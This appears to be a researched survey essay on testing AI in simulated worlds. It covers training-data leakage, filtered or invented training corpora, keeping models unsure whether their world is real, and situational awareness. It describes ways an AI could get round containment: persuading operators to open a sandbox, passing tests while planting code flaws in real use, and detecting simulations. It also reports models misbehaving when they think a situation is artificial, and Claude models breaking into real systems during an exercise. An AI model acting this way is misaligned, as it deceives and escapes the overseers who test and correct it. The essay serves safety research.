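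The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's knowledge ended before that quarter, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ended around the close of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), even though GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. This is only one pair of models, but the result is consistent with knowledge of the outcomes leaking into the forecasts.

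The models' written reasoning gave almost no sign of this. When Li and colleagues asked for reasoning along with the forecast, about 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the pretended date. For models trained to reason, the figure was nearly 99%, yet their scores on the two groups of questions differed by 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Reasoning models therefore did worst here, although the models best at answering like someone from 2018 in the earlier study were also reasoning models. The results probably differ because a model can deduce that the Olympics were due in 2020 but has no similar way to deduce how unsure it would have been about an election whose winner it knows.

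These results count against the role-play reply, although forecasting tournaments differ from life in a medieval village and none of these models had to stay in character for long. Computers and AI are among the most heavily covered subjects on the web, so if Li and colleagues are right about why political events leak, knowledge of them would be among the hardest to suppress. Cannell also relies on judges who read the agents' thoughts. Even if the judges found nothing about computers in a villager's thoughts, they could not conclude that knowledge of computers had not influenced the villager's actions.

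Even if the model played a miller flawlessly, the test would show developers only how it behaves in that role. The same weights would later run as an assistant or a programmer, with all their knowledge in use, and developers could not tell from the miller's conduct alone whether the miller's kindness would carry over.

### Containment without ignorance

An ordinary sandbox does not depend on the AI's ignorance, so the argument from pretraining does not apply to it. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, notes that Cannell is confident in containment mainly because the agents would not know what a simbox is. Byrnes thinks testing in simboxes is an excellent idea, but as an extra layer of protection on top of other reasons to expect an AI to be safe. He also wants someone to build highly secure sandbox software that can handle large machine-learning systems.

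Cannell considers his task easier than ordinary computer security. In another footnote to his 2022 essay, he points out that security sandboxes have to hold viruses and other programs designed to escape, whereas the makers of a simbox design the agent and its world to suit each other. They lose part of that advantage with a web-trained model. They still design the world, but the model learned about everything outside it from text written by millions of strangers. It would therefore be prudent to build the sandbox as if the model might try to escape.

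People set a sandbox's permissions and can change them. The 2022 post predicts that containment will fail this way, when a model persuades someone to grant it internet access. A web-trained model knows that there are people to persuade, so its operators need protections that do not depend on its ignorance, such as a rule that no one person can loosen the sandbox, or Cannell's limit on the model's output to little more than a score.

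## The case for training on text that leaves our world out

A language model brings knowledge of our world into a simulation because its developers trained it on text about our world. They could instead leave out certain subjects, such as people or AI, or use only text from before computers. Most ambitiously, they could invent a world and train the model on descriptions of it. Such a model might learn language and reasoning and still enter a simulated village with little idea of what lies outside it.

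Developers already change training text for other reasons. *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* notes that they can use machine-written text to clean up human writing and to supply kinds of text that people rarely or never write.

### Leaving out people

Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training text before a model learns from it. In their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for AI systems that know as little as possible about human beings. They give the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it in a sandbox on made-up city data, and the designs look good. The developers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

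Kumar and Garrabrant would more readily trust the AI if it knew about transit but not about people, because an AI that knows what people approve of may produce designs that merely look good. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 30% of its designs are good and that all of these look good to the developers. If the AI knows nothing about people and 10% of its bad designs also look good, a good-looking design has an 81% chance of being good. If the AI knows how to please its judges and 60% of its bad designs look good, the chance falls to 42%. Cannell wanted agents that do not know anyone is judging them, and Kumar and Garrabrant would also like them not to know the judges' tastes.

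Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small step from one that manipulates them, and that programming errors could do more harm in such a system. If a mistake reversed the goal of an AI that solves puzzles, the AI would presumably avoid solving them, but an AI built around human preferences might pursue whatever people most want to avoid. They do not consider these arguments decisive, and they admit that it is hard to tell an AI what to do without letting it learn about the people it is working for.

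A proposal called STEM AI applies the idea to training. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that examine its internals to check that it was not modeling anything else. The model might solve valuable problems, such as how proteins fold, without learning how to deceive people. But it would be little help in aligning later AIs with human wishes, since it would not have learned about humans. It might also build another AI that did model the outside world.

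Leaving people out of the text is hard because, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. This is obvious in engineering, where one can infer from a staircase design roughly how long its users' legs are. Engineering problems may also cover processors and networks, in which case the training text would contain something about the machine the model runs on, but not about how to talk an operator into helping it. If developers filtered out computers and AI but kept the people, the text would cover how to persuade an operator and leave out the machine.

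### Text from before computers

Choosing text by date is simpler, at least in principle, than judging the subject of every page. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text from before 1931. They built it partly for the pleasure of talking to it and partly to study how language models work, and containment was not among their stated aims. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the training text was 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The model's output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a time of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

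Experiments can show how well a cutoff date keeps later knowledge out, but even a perfect cutoff at 1930 would leave in much that matters for a closed simulation. By then, people had written for centuries about human psychology and how swindlers work, so Chalmers's worry about letting an AI read human texts applies almost in full. The model could also know about Descartes's demon, which deceives him about the whole external world, and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which the robots kill nearly everyone.

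Computers were close to being invented. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists, and in his proof he described a machine that could carry out any computation. A capable enough model with the question in its training text might find the same answer. Developers could choose an earlier date, but they would have less text to train on, and that text would still describe humans.

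### A world with no people like us

In a 2026 post that calls a model's knowledge of our world a map, the LessWrong user ZZZZZZ proposes replacing the map. Today's models would write a huge body of text about a consistent world nothing like ours, and the next model would be trained on that text alone.

The post's main complaint is about the order in which AI companies train models. They first teach a model how our world works and what its own place in it is, then train it not to misuse that knowledge. The post compares this to giving someone a building's plans, with every exit marked and an account of how the guards think, and then trying to talk them out of leaving. Under the proposal, knowledge of the real world would never enter the weights. When the model had real work to do, its operators would put the few facts it needed into its context.

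Training on text that leaves our world out might help with a danger that monitoring handles badly. A very capable AI could get what it wants through many small moves, none of which looks suspicious by itself. But to plan those moves, it would have to predict how people would react at each stage, and a model trained on text about an invented world would have no accurate picture of people.

The author would add a second AI to watch for thoughts of escape, and decoys to tempt a model inclined to escape. Even with these safeguards, the author describes the scheme as a way to manage an AI that nobody trusts, and hopes it would give people enough time to become smarter and solve alignment properly. The author thinks somebody could build it but doubts that anyone with enough computing power will try.

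### Do gaps give away what is missing?

Liron Shapira objects that knowledge is too connected for anyone to hide reality from a superintelligence, and he gives special relativity as an example. Maxwell's equations give light a single speed, but Newton's mechanics implies that the speed an observer measures should depend on how the observer is moving. Careful experiments in the 1880s found no such effect. A library that contained all of this but left out relativity would contain a contradiction that relativity resolves.

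Leaving computers out of otherwise modern text would create the same kind of gap. The model would read about enormous companies with no apparent product, and about millions of people who spend their working day looking at something on a desk. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists limiting an AI's information as one way to restrict what it can do. According to the summary of that passage in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, a strong AI may infer a lot from very little.

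Yudkowsky put this more boldly in *That Alien Message*, claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The computational physicist titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the frames do not contain the necessary evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. Scientists preferred Einstein's theory to Newton's because of a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun, and a webcam pointed at an apple records neither. The post includes pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal later reveals are computer graphics whose code includes neither theory of gravity.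 An AI that might be looking at a simulation has to take seriously any physics that somebody could program.

This supports the reply to Shapira in the invented-world proposal. An AI could rediscover relativity from a censored library because the library would still contain people's observations of light. A library about an invented world contains only what its writers made up. If they forgot to explain the tides, a clever reader might work out that something was missing, but nothing in the text would connect the missing explanation to our Moon. The post mentions *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is the set of a television show. Truman lives in an ordinary American town that has televisions, so he mainly has to work out that he is on television, while a model trained on text about an invented world would have much more to work out.

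Some knowledge, however, has to be the same in both worlds. The writers can invent new gods and animals, but they cannot make seven plus five equal thirteen without spoiling every calculation in the text. A model that learned to reason from such text would learn our logic and arithmetic, and could then prove our theorems. *That Alien Message* similarly argues that mathematicians who evolved under different physics would still invent vector spaces and calculus. They could presumably also invent the Turing machine, which came out of a question about logic. A capable model might therefore arrive at the idea of a simulated world without having read about computers.

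That idea alone would not tell the model much about us. No theorem implies that the people outside have ten fingers or keep their AI systems in data centres. The proposal assumes that a model will think of simulations and would leave the idea in place, so the overlap in mathematics barely weakens the case.

The test world's physics does not need to overlap with ours nearly as much. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* argues that the exact physics of a test world hardly matters, because an intelligent agent learns whatever physics it finds. Developers who want the model to design bridges for us afterwards have a reason to keep the physics close to ours, since they will later have to correct any law they change. But the model learns something true about the outside world from every real law they include.

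### Fingerprints of the writers

A more serious difficulty, which the proposal also raises, is that web-trained models would write the first version of the invented world and might accidentally leave traces of ours that no human reader would notice. The proposal notes that current models can guess who wrote a few unpublished sentences, or where a photo of a nearly empty sky was taken. A later model might find such traces in its own training text.

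Ordinary English is full of traces of our world. July is named after Julius Caesar, the volt after Alessandro Volta and the sandwich after an English earl. A model trained only on text about an invented world could not infer Caesar from "July", so such words alone may be harmless. Counting in tens would be a better clue to our world if the invented world's inhabitants had eight fingers. The writers could invent a new language and a new way of counting, but a web-trained model given this task would probably base them on the human ones in its training data.

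Human psychology would be harder to disguise. A model that learned storytelling from people may write about giant crabs, but the crabs will tend to act like people, envying their brothers and quarreling over their inheritance. Another model trained on billions of these stories would learn a lot about how to win a crab's trust, and much of it might work on us. That model could have a fairly good picture of people without knowing that they exist, which weakens the argument about subtle manipulation, since that argument depends on the model having no accurate picture of people.

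Pretraining makes matters worse because it rewards a model for picking up any regularity that helps it predict the next token, including ones the writers never intended. *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* treats a similar effect as an advantage. Smaller models can learn to think by copying the written reasoning of more powerful ones, and they end up copying the powerful models' picture of the world too, which is useful if that picture is supposed to be passed on.

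Faint traces of the writers could add up to a great deal of evidence. If each token favoured the truth about them over some alternative by only a millionth of a bit, and every token added new evidence, ten trillion tokens would supply ten million bits. But *That Alien Message* acknowledges that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version. titotal makes the same point with video, where one more frame of a falling apple tells you almost nothing after the first 2,000. A habit that runs through the whole corpus therefore counts roughly once. The danger depends on how many different traces there are, and human writing probably contains a great many.

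The proposed remedy is for each generation of models to find fingerprints of our world and remove them from the next generation's training text. A further claimed advantage is that these models could not secretly slant the text towards a real-world goal, because they would not know what the real world was like. This is reasonable for later generations, but it cannot be true of the first, since today's models know our world very well. Ignorance would also make the later models poor at cleaning the text. They could smooth out oddities they noticed, but a model that had only ever seen people count in tens would have no reason to think it odd. The proposal concedes that the margin is tight and that a model which reconstructed the real world would be disastrous for the scheme.

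Cannell's simulated worlds have the same weakness. Even in versions more elaborate than the text adventure narrated by a language model, he expects simulating large regions and long periods to resemble storytelling by a language model. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, human writers design the worlds with the help of language models, and the simulation engine fills in everything from cities to blades of grass. An agent trained from scratch would therefore spend its life surrounded by the output of a system trained on data about our world. It would see far less text than a model does in pretraining, which should help. Building the world from simple rules instead of prose should also help. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a world generated by such rules to be much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on human text and video.

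### Real work brings real facts

Suppose a model has been trained only on text about an invented world, with all traces of ours removed. To plan a real transit system, it would need to be told how many passengers there are, how much room they take up, when they go to work and how long they will tolerate waiting. To develop a drug, it would need a large part of human biology. The operators can choose the facts carefully, but the more useful the work is, the more those facts are likely to reveal about our world.

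A commenter on the 2026 post thought the hard part would be doing without AI trained on the real world, since nearly every current use of AI depends on it. The author replied that a weaker AI that knew about our world could decide what each job required and pass only that to the stronger AI, but admitted that this would be hard to do in practice.

Keeping the facts in the context lets the operators delete them when the job is finished. But the operators will have to supply the facts again for the next job, and a long project may require a great many at once. If the developers want the model to improve with practice, they will be tempted to train it on its past work, which would put the facts into the weights.

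Once the model receives facts about our world, it is no longer in a closed simulated world, even if its weights contain no such facts. Cannell avoids this by never giving his test agents real work. The agent trained afterwards for use in our world could know whatever its job requires, but the developers would have tested only related agents that lacked this knowledge.

The greatest worry raised in the invented-world proposal is theft of the weights. They would hold the model's abilities even without knowledge of our world, so a thief who copied them could supply the missing facts and run the model with no one watching.

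## The case for keeping a model unsure whether its world is real

Leaving our world out of a model's training text makes the model less useful. Another approach lets the model know everything about our world but tries to keep it unsure whether it is currently acting in that world or in a simulation. Similarly, a bank clerk can know that banks pay mystery shoppers to pose as customers and report on the service, and still be unable to identify one who acts like a customer.

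Chalmers thinks humans are in a similar position. *Illusory world skepticism* (Schneider, 2024) quotes his view that "we can't know we are not in a simulation." *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers, 2024) considers two main reasons why we might not be: conscious simulated people might be impossible, or the beings able to make them might not make many. If each reason has a 90% chance of being right and the two are independent, there is a 10% × 10% = 1% chance that most humanlike beings live in simulations. Knowing how computers work does not rule out this possibility, and people who had never heard of computers would be less likely to think of it.

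### How clues change the odds

The potatoes and the modern English in the simulated medieval village each multiplied a model's odds. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, does this for any number of clues:

odds after the clues = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is the probability of seeing a clue in a simulation divided by the probability of seeing it in the real world. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to "this is a simulation", which is odds of 1 to 9. Its later opinion depends on what it sees:

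| What the model sees | Combined factor | Odds of a simulation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent clues, each twice as likely in a simulation | 2⁵ = 32 | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| Anything at all, if the simulation is a perfect copy | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Five independent clues, each twice as likely in the real world | 1/32 | 1 to 288 | 0.3% |

If one careless scriptwriter caused all five clues, they might be little more evidence than a single clue, which would raise the probability only to 18%. The middle row shows the result that Rosas and colleagues found for worlds that share an interface.

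An agent raised in a village without computers may never have considered that anything exists outside its world. Its odds for that possibility are then zero, and until it thinks of the possibility, no clue can raise them, because evidence multiplies the odds and any number times zero is zero. A closed simulated world depends on those odds staying at zero. A model that assigns a 10% probability to being in a simulation already has a hypothesis that includes people outside who run it, and it can plan for the case in which they exist.

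A perfect copy of a person's surroundings is extremely hard to make. Chalmers considers a simulation that contains New York and nothing beyond it. A New Yorker who comes home from San Francisco needs detailed memories of the trip, and the builders have to generate them from a detailed model of San Francisco. News reports, webcams and video calls with Californians raise the same problem. Unless the builders tamper with the inhabitants' minds, he thinks, they will soon have to simulate much of the Earth. The exception is a tiny simulation, such as one of a person alone in a room thinking about philosophy for a few minutes.

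A lot of what language models do resembles that room. A model often begins a conversation with no memory of earlier ones, reads a few pages of text and answers, so a tester can copy its surroundings with almost no effort by sending it a real user's words. An agent that browses the web for a week is more like the New Yorker. Vojta and Tomáš point out in *If this were a test, how much would it cost?* that even lying to an AI about the date would take immense resources if it had free access to the internet.

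### What a model does when it cannot tell

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of what testers gain from an AI's uncertainty. In the model, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it wants to put security flaws into real code. The assistant knows all of this.

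If the model can recognise the tests, it writes secure code in all 1,000 of them and then inserts flaws elsewhere. A perfect score therefore leaves the company's estimate unchanged at 50%.

If it cannot recognise them, it has to choose one probability p of inserting a flaw and apply it to every task. Say that it gains one point for each flaw in real use and nothing for secure code. Its expected score is

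(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The first factor is the chance that the assistant gets through the tests without inserting a flaw, and the second is the number of flaws it can then expect to insert. The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001. With that policy, it passes only about 37% of the time, and when it does, it inserts about 10 flaws in 10,000 tasks. A pass also lowers the company's estimate of the chance that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%.

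The paper's general formula supports a stronger conclusion. If the assistant gets even a thousandth as much value from secure code in real use as it gets from a flaw, its best policy is never to insert one, because the risk of losing all 10,000 tasks outweighs anything it could gain from a flaw. In this case, a misaligned AI is harmless for as long as it is unsure whether its world is real.

The model's uncertainty may not last. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that usually can't tell whether its world is real but sometimes comes across proof. If real use often provides proof, the assistant can write secure code whenever it is in doubt and insert flaws only when it is certain. It will then pass every test, however many the company runs. If tests often provide proof instead, a task without proof is probably real, so the assistant inserts flaws there. Such a task could still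 be a test, so the company may catch it. On this analysis, testers should worry at least as much about things an AI could see only in the real world as about flaws in their simulations.

These are toy models, as the paper acknowledges. A real assistant could, for instance, insert flaws that the testers fail to recognise as flaws.

### Simulations inside simulations

Some people hope to keep an AI from ever becoming certain that its world is real by moving it through a series of simulations. *Achieving AI alignment through deliberate uncertainty in multiagent systems* describes one version, which its author calls a crazy idea that probably won't work. An AI that has known only tic-tac-toe moves to Skyrim, a large fantasy video game, and later to the real world. The second step may look smaller than the first, so the AI might expect another world beyond ours. Other AIs would supervise it and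 could edit its thoughts. They would sometimes make it believe it had escaped, then punish it if it misbehaved, so an AI that really escaped would suspect another trick. The author compares this approach to making the AI religious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a similar plan in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they have heard it from AI researchers, some of them uncomfortably senior. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, then release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. When the AI reached the real world and saw a chance to seize power, it might hold back in case this was another simulation and its true makers were still watching.

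The plan tries to raise the AI's starting odds that its world is simulated. If an AI has lived in nine worlds, all simulated, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance that a run will continue, gives a probability of (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or odds of 10 to 1, that the tenth is simulated too. But this assumes the tenth world is the same kind as the others. A single observation that is 1,000 times as likely in the real world would cut the odds to 1 to 100.

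The supplement lists several candidates for such an observation. Reality is far larger and more detailed than any simulation we could build, and it contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. Its physical laws also account for the AI's origin, since they could produce apes that build computers, whereas nothing in the laws of Minecraft could produce a mind like the AI's. Reality also reacts in ways that would be too hard to fake. If a superintelligence made a brilliant trade on the stock market, people and firms might respond with a billion trades of their own over the next day. The operators of a simulation could easily generate that many stupid trades, but not that many intelligent ones.

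Soares's *Distinguishing test from training* adds that our physics may be simpler than Minecraft's source code, so our universe looks like something that could exist by itself. Soares grants that the operators could still deceive a superintelligence by editing its mind, for example by giving it a false memory of having measured enormous computing power. The AI could respond by using that supposed power to find the prime factors of a huge number, a notoriously slow calculation, and making its later reasoning depend on the answer. If the factors were false, errors would appear throughout its reasoning, and the operators would have to hide every one.

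The nested proposal had included something like this editing, with a supervisor making the smallest change that would stop the AI from noticing an inconsistency. Soares replies that anyone who understood an AI well enough to do this could build one that did not need deceiving. *The Reverse Basilisk* similarly argues that a creator clever enough to keep a superintelligence guessing would have better ways to check its alignment. These arguments seem right for a superintelligence that is actively looking for the truth, but a weaker AI would require much less editing.

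### Which objections apply to present models

A web-trained model's training data describes how companies build language models, so the model can infer that a video game could not have produced it. But testers rarely need a model to believe that a game is all there is. They usually invent a company or a user and place it in our world. The size of the universe and the history of AI are the same whether or not that company or user exists, so these facts have a factor of 1 in the odds formula and give the model no evidence about whether it is being tested.

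A weaker form of the objection about hard-to-simulate reactions could apply to present-day agents, because a sensible reply to a message sent to a stranger is some evidence that the world is real. But a language model can fake one stranger, and faking a few is not much harder. The stock-market and prime-factor examples concern a superintelligence, because the first needs trades that no human could have made and the second needs an AI that can guard its thoughts against its makers.

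In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models taking part in security exercises had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise and broken into those of three organisations. Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Thought the Internet Was a Simulation* reports that a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. One model stopped when it realised that it had reached a real system, but the others carried on.

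### Doubt does not always make an AI careful

The incident supports the claim that a knowledgeable model can be wrong about whether its surroundings are real, but it weakens the hope that doubt will make a model cautious. The nested proposal assumes that an AI that suspects it is in a simulation will imagine a strict judge outside it, but the AI may instead imagine a game in which nobody gets hurt.

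Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* (2026) examines how Gemini, the company's own model, behaves when it believes its situation is artificial. The researchers gave Gemini tasks that pressured it to act unethically, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data was missing. A second model read Gemini's reasoning and sorted the runs in which Gemini had clearly decided that the situation was artificial. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it thought it was in a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. In one run it recognised an ethics test, manipulated the data anyway and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle". These are correlations, and Google DeepMind does not claim to have shown that the beliefs caused the behaviour. Still, they give developers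 little reason to expect a model to act cautiously just because it doubts that its world is real.

Doubt can also make a model less useful. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, reports that Gemini 3 mistook the current date for a future one and treated a newsletter about real events as fiction, so it edited the text for flow and consistency. *Gemini's hypothetical present* describes the model working through real news as if it were an elaborate hypothetical. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but took a long time to do so.

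Expecting a judge will influence an AI only if it has something to gain or lose. A commenter on the nested proposal imagined an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible. Nothing it does in a simulation will make a real paperclip, so it would act as though its world were real even if it thought that was unlikely.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) tries to solve this by offering a real reward. He accepts that present-day humans could not build a simulation good enough to fool an AI that had taken over the world. But if humanity survives and prospers, its descendants could build one with far better AI. He proposes that they simulate many worlds in which an AI has just taken over. An AI that spares the humans would receive ten real planets, and one that harms them would get at best a server to run on.

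Now consider an AI that has really taken over and cannot tell. By sparing humanity it gives up one planet, the Earth, if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is simulated. Where q is the probability of a simulation, and the AI values each planet equally, sparing us pays if

10q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/11, or about 9%

A model that started at 10% and never found a clue would barely qualify. Matolcsi expects an AI to become more confident over time that its world is real, as it spreads to regions nobody would bother to simulate. He therefore requires it to alter its own code early on so that it can never harm the humans later.

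Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such ideas would move a superintelligence. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they see no particular reason for imagined simulators to favour an AI that treats us well, and they note that the AI could just as easily imagine aliens who want us dead. Matolcsi answers that our own descendants would have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in history. The bargain then depends on how likely humanity is to have such descendants, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to test a model today.

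### Good conduct under constant suspicion

Suppose developers make a model always suspect that it is being tested, and it behaves well in every test they give it. How much should that reassure them?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is equally likely to be kind or selfish, and that a kind model behaves well in 99% of tests. If a selfish model behaves well in only 20% of tests when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, one good result raises the probability that the model is kind from 50% to 83%. If suspicion makes the selfish model behave well in 95% of tests, the same result raises that probability to only 51%. The same reasoning applied to the transit designs, where looking good was weaker evidence once the AI knew its judges' tastes.

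Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this. If a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, passing a finite set of tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when it sees those signs. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when told explicitly in the prompt that it was being evaluated, but behaved differently when this was only implied.

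Something similar may happen without anyone training for it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's research in which a model hardly ever misbehaved in evaluations but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, it misbehaved more. Some of the increase may have been a side effect of the intervention, but it still makes the original good results hard to take at face value.

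A defender of constant suspicion could reply that motives do not matter. If the model suspects a test just as strongly in real use, it should behave just as well there, so the test results carry over. This reply is fair while the suspicion lasts, and the equation for the coding assistant predicts the same result. But tests of a suspicious model reveal very little about what it would do if it found convincing proof that nobody was testing it. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes giving AI systems a worldview called Simulation Theology, compares the problem to psychopaths who follow the rules in prison and exploit people when they expect to get away with it.

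Developers who want a model to be cautious would like it to mistake real use for a test. Training it to be suspicious everywhere helps them, but it hinders developers who want to learn the model's character and would therefore like it to mistake tests for real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

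## Does general knowledge tell a model where it is?

A model trained on the web could recognize that even a flawless medieval village was simulated, but only if it knew that it was a language model. Pretraining clearly teaches a model about the history of computing, but people disagree about whether the model also learns that it is a computer program, and whether it can tell what is happening to it.

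A person can know facts about himself and still lack self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of which thing in the world one is and where one is. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with an imaginary Brad Pitt who wakes up with amnesia so severe that he does not know who he is. He then reads a newspaper story about an actor called Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the story.

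For a language model in a simulated village, it helps to separate three levels of knowledge:

- Facts about the world: computers exist, and people use them to run games set in villages.
- Facts about AI systems: companies train language models on text and test them in invented situations before releasing them.
- Self-locating knowledge: "I am a language model, and this village may be one of those invented situations."

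A model with complete knowledge of AI testing but no self-locating knowledge would be like Pitt with his newspaper. It would have the facts it needed to recognize that the village was fake, but no reason to apply them.

### What predicting text requires

Sceptics doubt that pretraining could teach a model where it is. Suppose a model in training has to continue a news story about a protest outside an AI company. The best guess at the next word depends on how reporters write about protests, and is the same whether the model belongs to that company, a competitor or a university.

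The loss formula supports the sceptics, because it contains only the text and the probabilities the model assigned to it. Two models that assign the same probabilities get the same loss, even if only one of them has an accurate belief about what it is. A model also learns little about itself from sentences that begin "I am", since nearly all of those on the web are about somebody else.

One reply is that a model could infer what it is from probabilities, since very few things predict internet text one token at a time, and nearly all of them are language models running on computer chips. This is a good inference for a system already trying to infer what it is, but the sceptic argues that predicting text gives a model no reason to try.

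Berglund and colleagues think a large enough model might still work out where it is. Its picture of the world would include earlier language models, the companies that made them and the hardware they run on, and adding itself would make that picture more accurate. They suggest this could happen even if it did not improve the model's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that rewards only better predictions. They also mention that it might improve them.

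In *Scheming AIs*, an analysis of whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) finds it very plausible that models somewhat better than humans will absorb huge amounts of general information, including how machine learning works. He is less sure that a model learns much about its own situation from pretraining, or develops much of a self-concept at all. In a footnote, he tells any model learning to predict his report that it is in training at OpenAI, on a particular server, then admits that he made up the details and that the company might be Google. He says it is unclear what a model should conclude from such a passage.

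Later training is more direct, since developers train models to say things like "I'm GPT-4, a language model trained by OpenAI". A model might have incorporated this fact into its representation of the world, or it might only have memorised the reply to questions about what it is. Carlsmith is wary of relying on memorisation as the explanation when a model uses the claim sensibly across many kinds of conversation.

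Some jobs also require a model to know about its own situation. Carlsmith gives the example of a robot butler, which has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants and what time it is to schedule appointments. He thinks much of this also applies to an assistant that works on someone's computer, answers their email and can read about its own developer online. Other jobs, such as coding, may require less self-locating knowledge, and he recommends exploring ways to avoid it. But without active efforts to prevent it, he expects certain kinds of advanced AI to have fairly complete knowledge of their own situation.

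The operators of a simulated village control what a model encounters there, but they cannot withhold what it learned about itself in earlier training. The model may not need much of this knowledge, either. Carlsmith points out that a model could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will do better by performing well now and seeking power later.

### Acting on facts from training documents

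To use what it has read about AI testing, a model has to act on facts that appear in its training documents but not in its context. Berglund and colleagues tested this ability by fine-tuning GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. Then they gave the model an English question and asked for Pangolin's answer. The prompt did not mention German, the training documents contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, and the model could not write out any reasoning first.

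When the training documents repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, the model responded correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before the training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When the documents described each chatbot in 300 different ways, the figure rose to 17%. The second version is closer to pretraining, because facts about real AI systems also appear on the web in many different wordings.

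A harder version named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best model succeeded 9% of the time. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

Another experiment showed how such a fact could help a model exploit a test. Researchers trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with this reward:

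reward = how positive the review is (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The prompt was in English, so a model was unlikely to find the bonus by accident. After 500 training steps, a model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, and its average reward reached about 9.2. A model that had not read about Pangolin never found the bonus, and its average reward stayed at about 0.95.

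These experiments show that a model can act on something it has read, but they don't test self-location. The prompt always identified the chatbot by its name or its maker, so the model never had to work out which chatbot it was.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes later experiments by Betley and colleagues that came closer. Models trained to make high-risk decisions or write insecure code could describe these habits, though nobody had trained them to do so. They had therefore learned something about themselves rather than about a named third party. But a model that knows it takes risks may still not know where it is.

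### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, or SAD, with more than 12,000 questions in 16 tasks. Inspect Evals' guide *SAD* explains how to run the five multiple-choice tasks known as SAD-mini. In one question, the model is given a short text and must choose the stage at which it would most likely have received the text: pretraining, later training, testing or real use.

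Inspect Evals reran these tasks in December 2025 on two models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. Only the prompt for Opus included a reminder that it was a language model.

| What the questions cover | Claude 3 Haiku, no reminder | Claude 3 Opus, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about language models | 79% | 86% |
| Facts about itself that would be different for a human | 60% | 95% |
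| What it can influence | 58% | 84% |
| Which of four stages a text belongs to | 30% | 47% |
| Whether a text comes from testing or real use | 50% | 52% |

Guessing would score 25% on the four stages and 50% on the choice between testing and real use. Both models knew a good deal about language models, but Haiku did little or no better than guessing about its own stage, and Opus clearly beat guessing only when there were four options. Opus's 95% is also less impressive because the reminder supplied part of the self-locating knowledge that the task was meant to measure. We can't use Haiku's 60% to work out how much the reminder helped, because Haiku is a weaker model.

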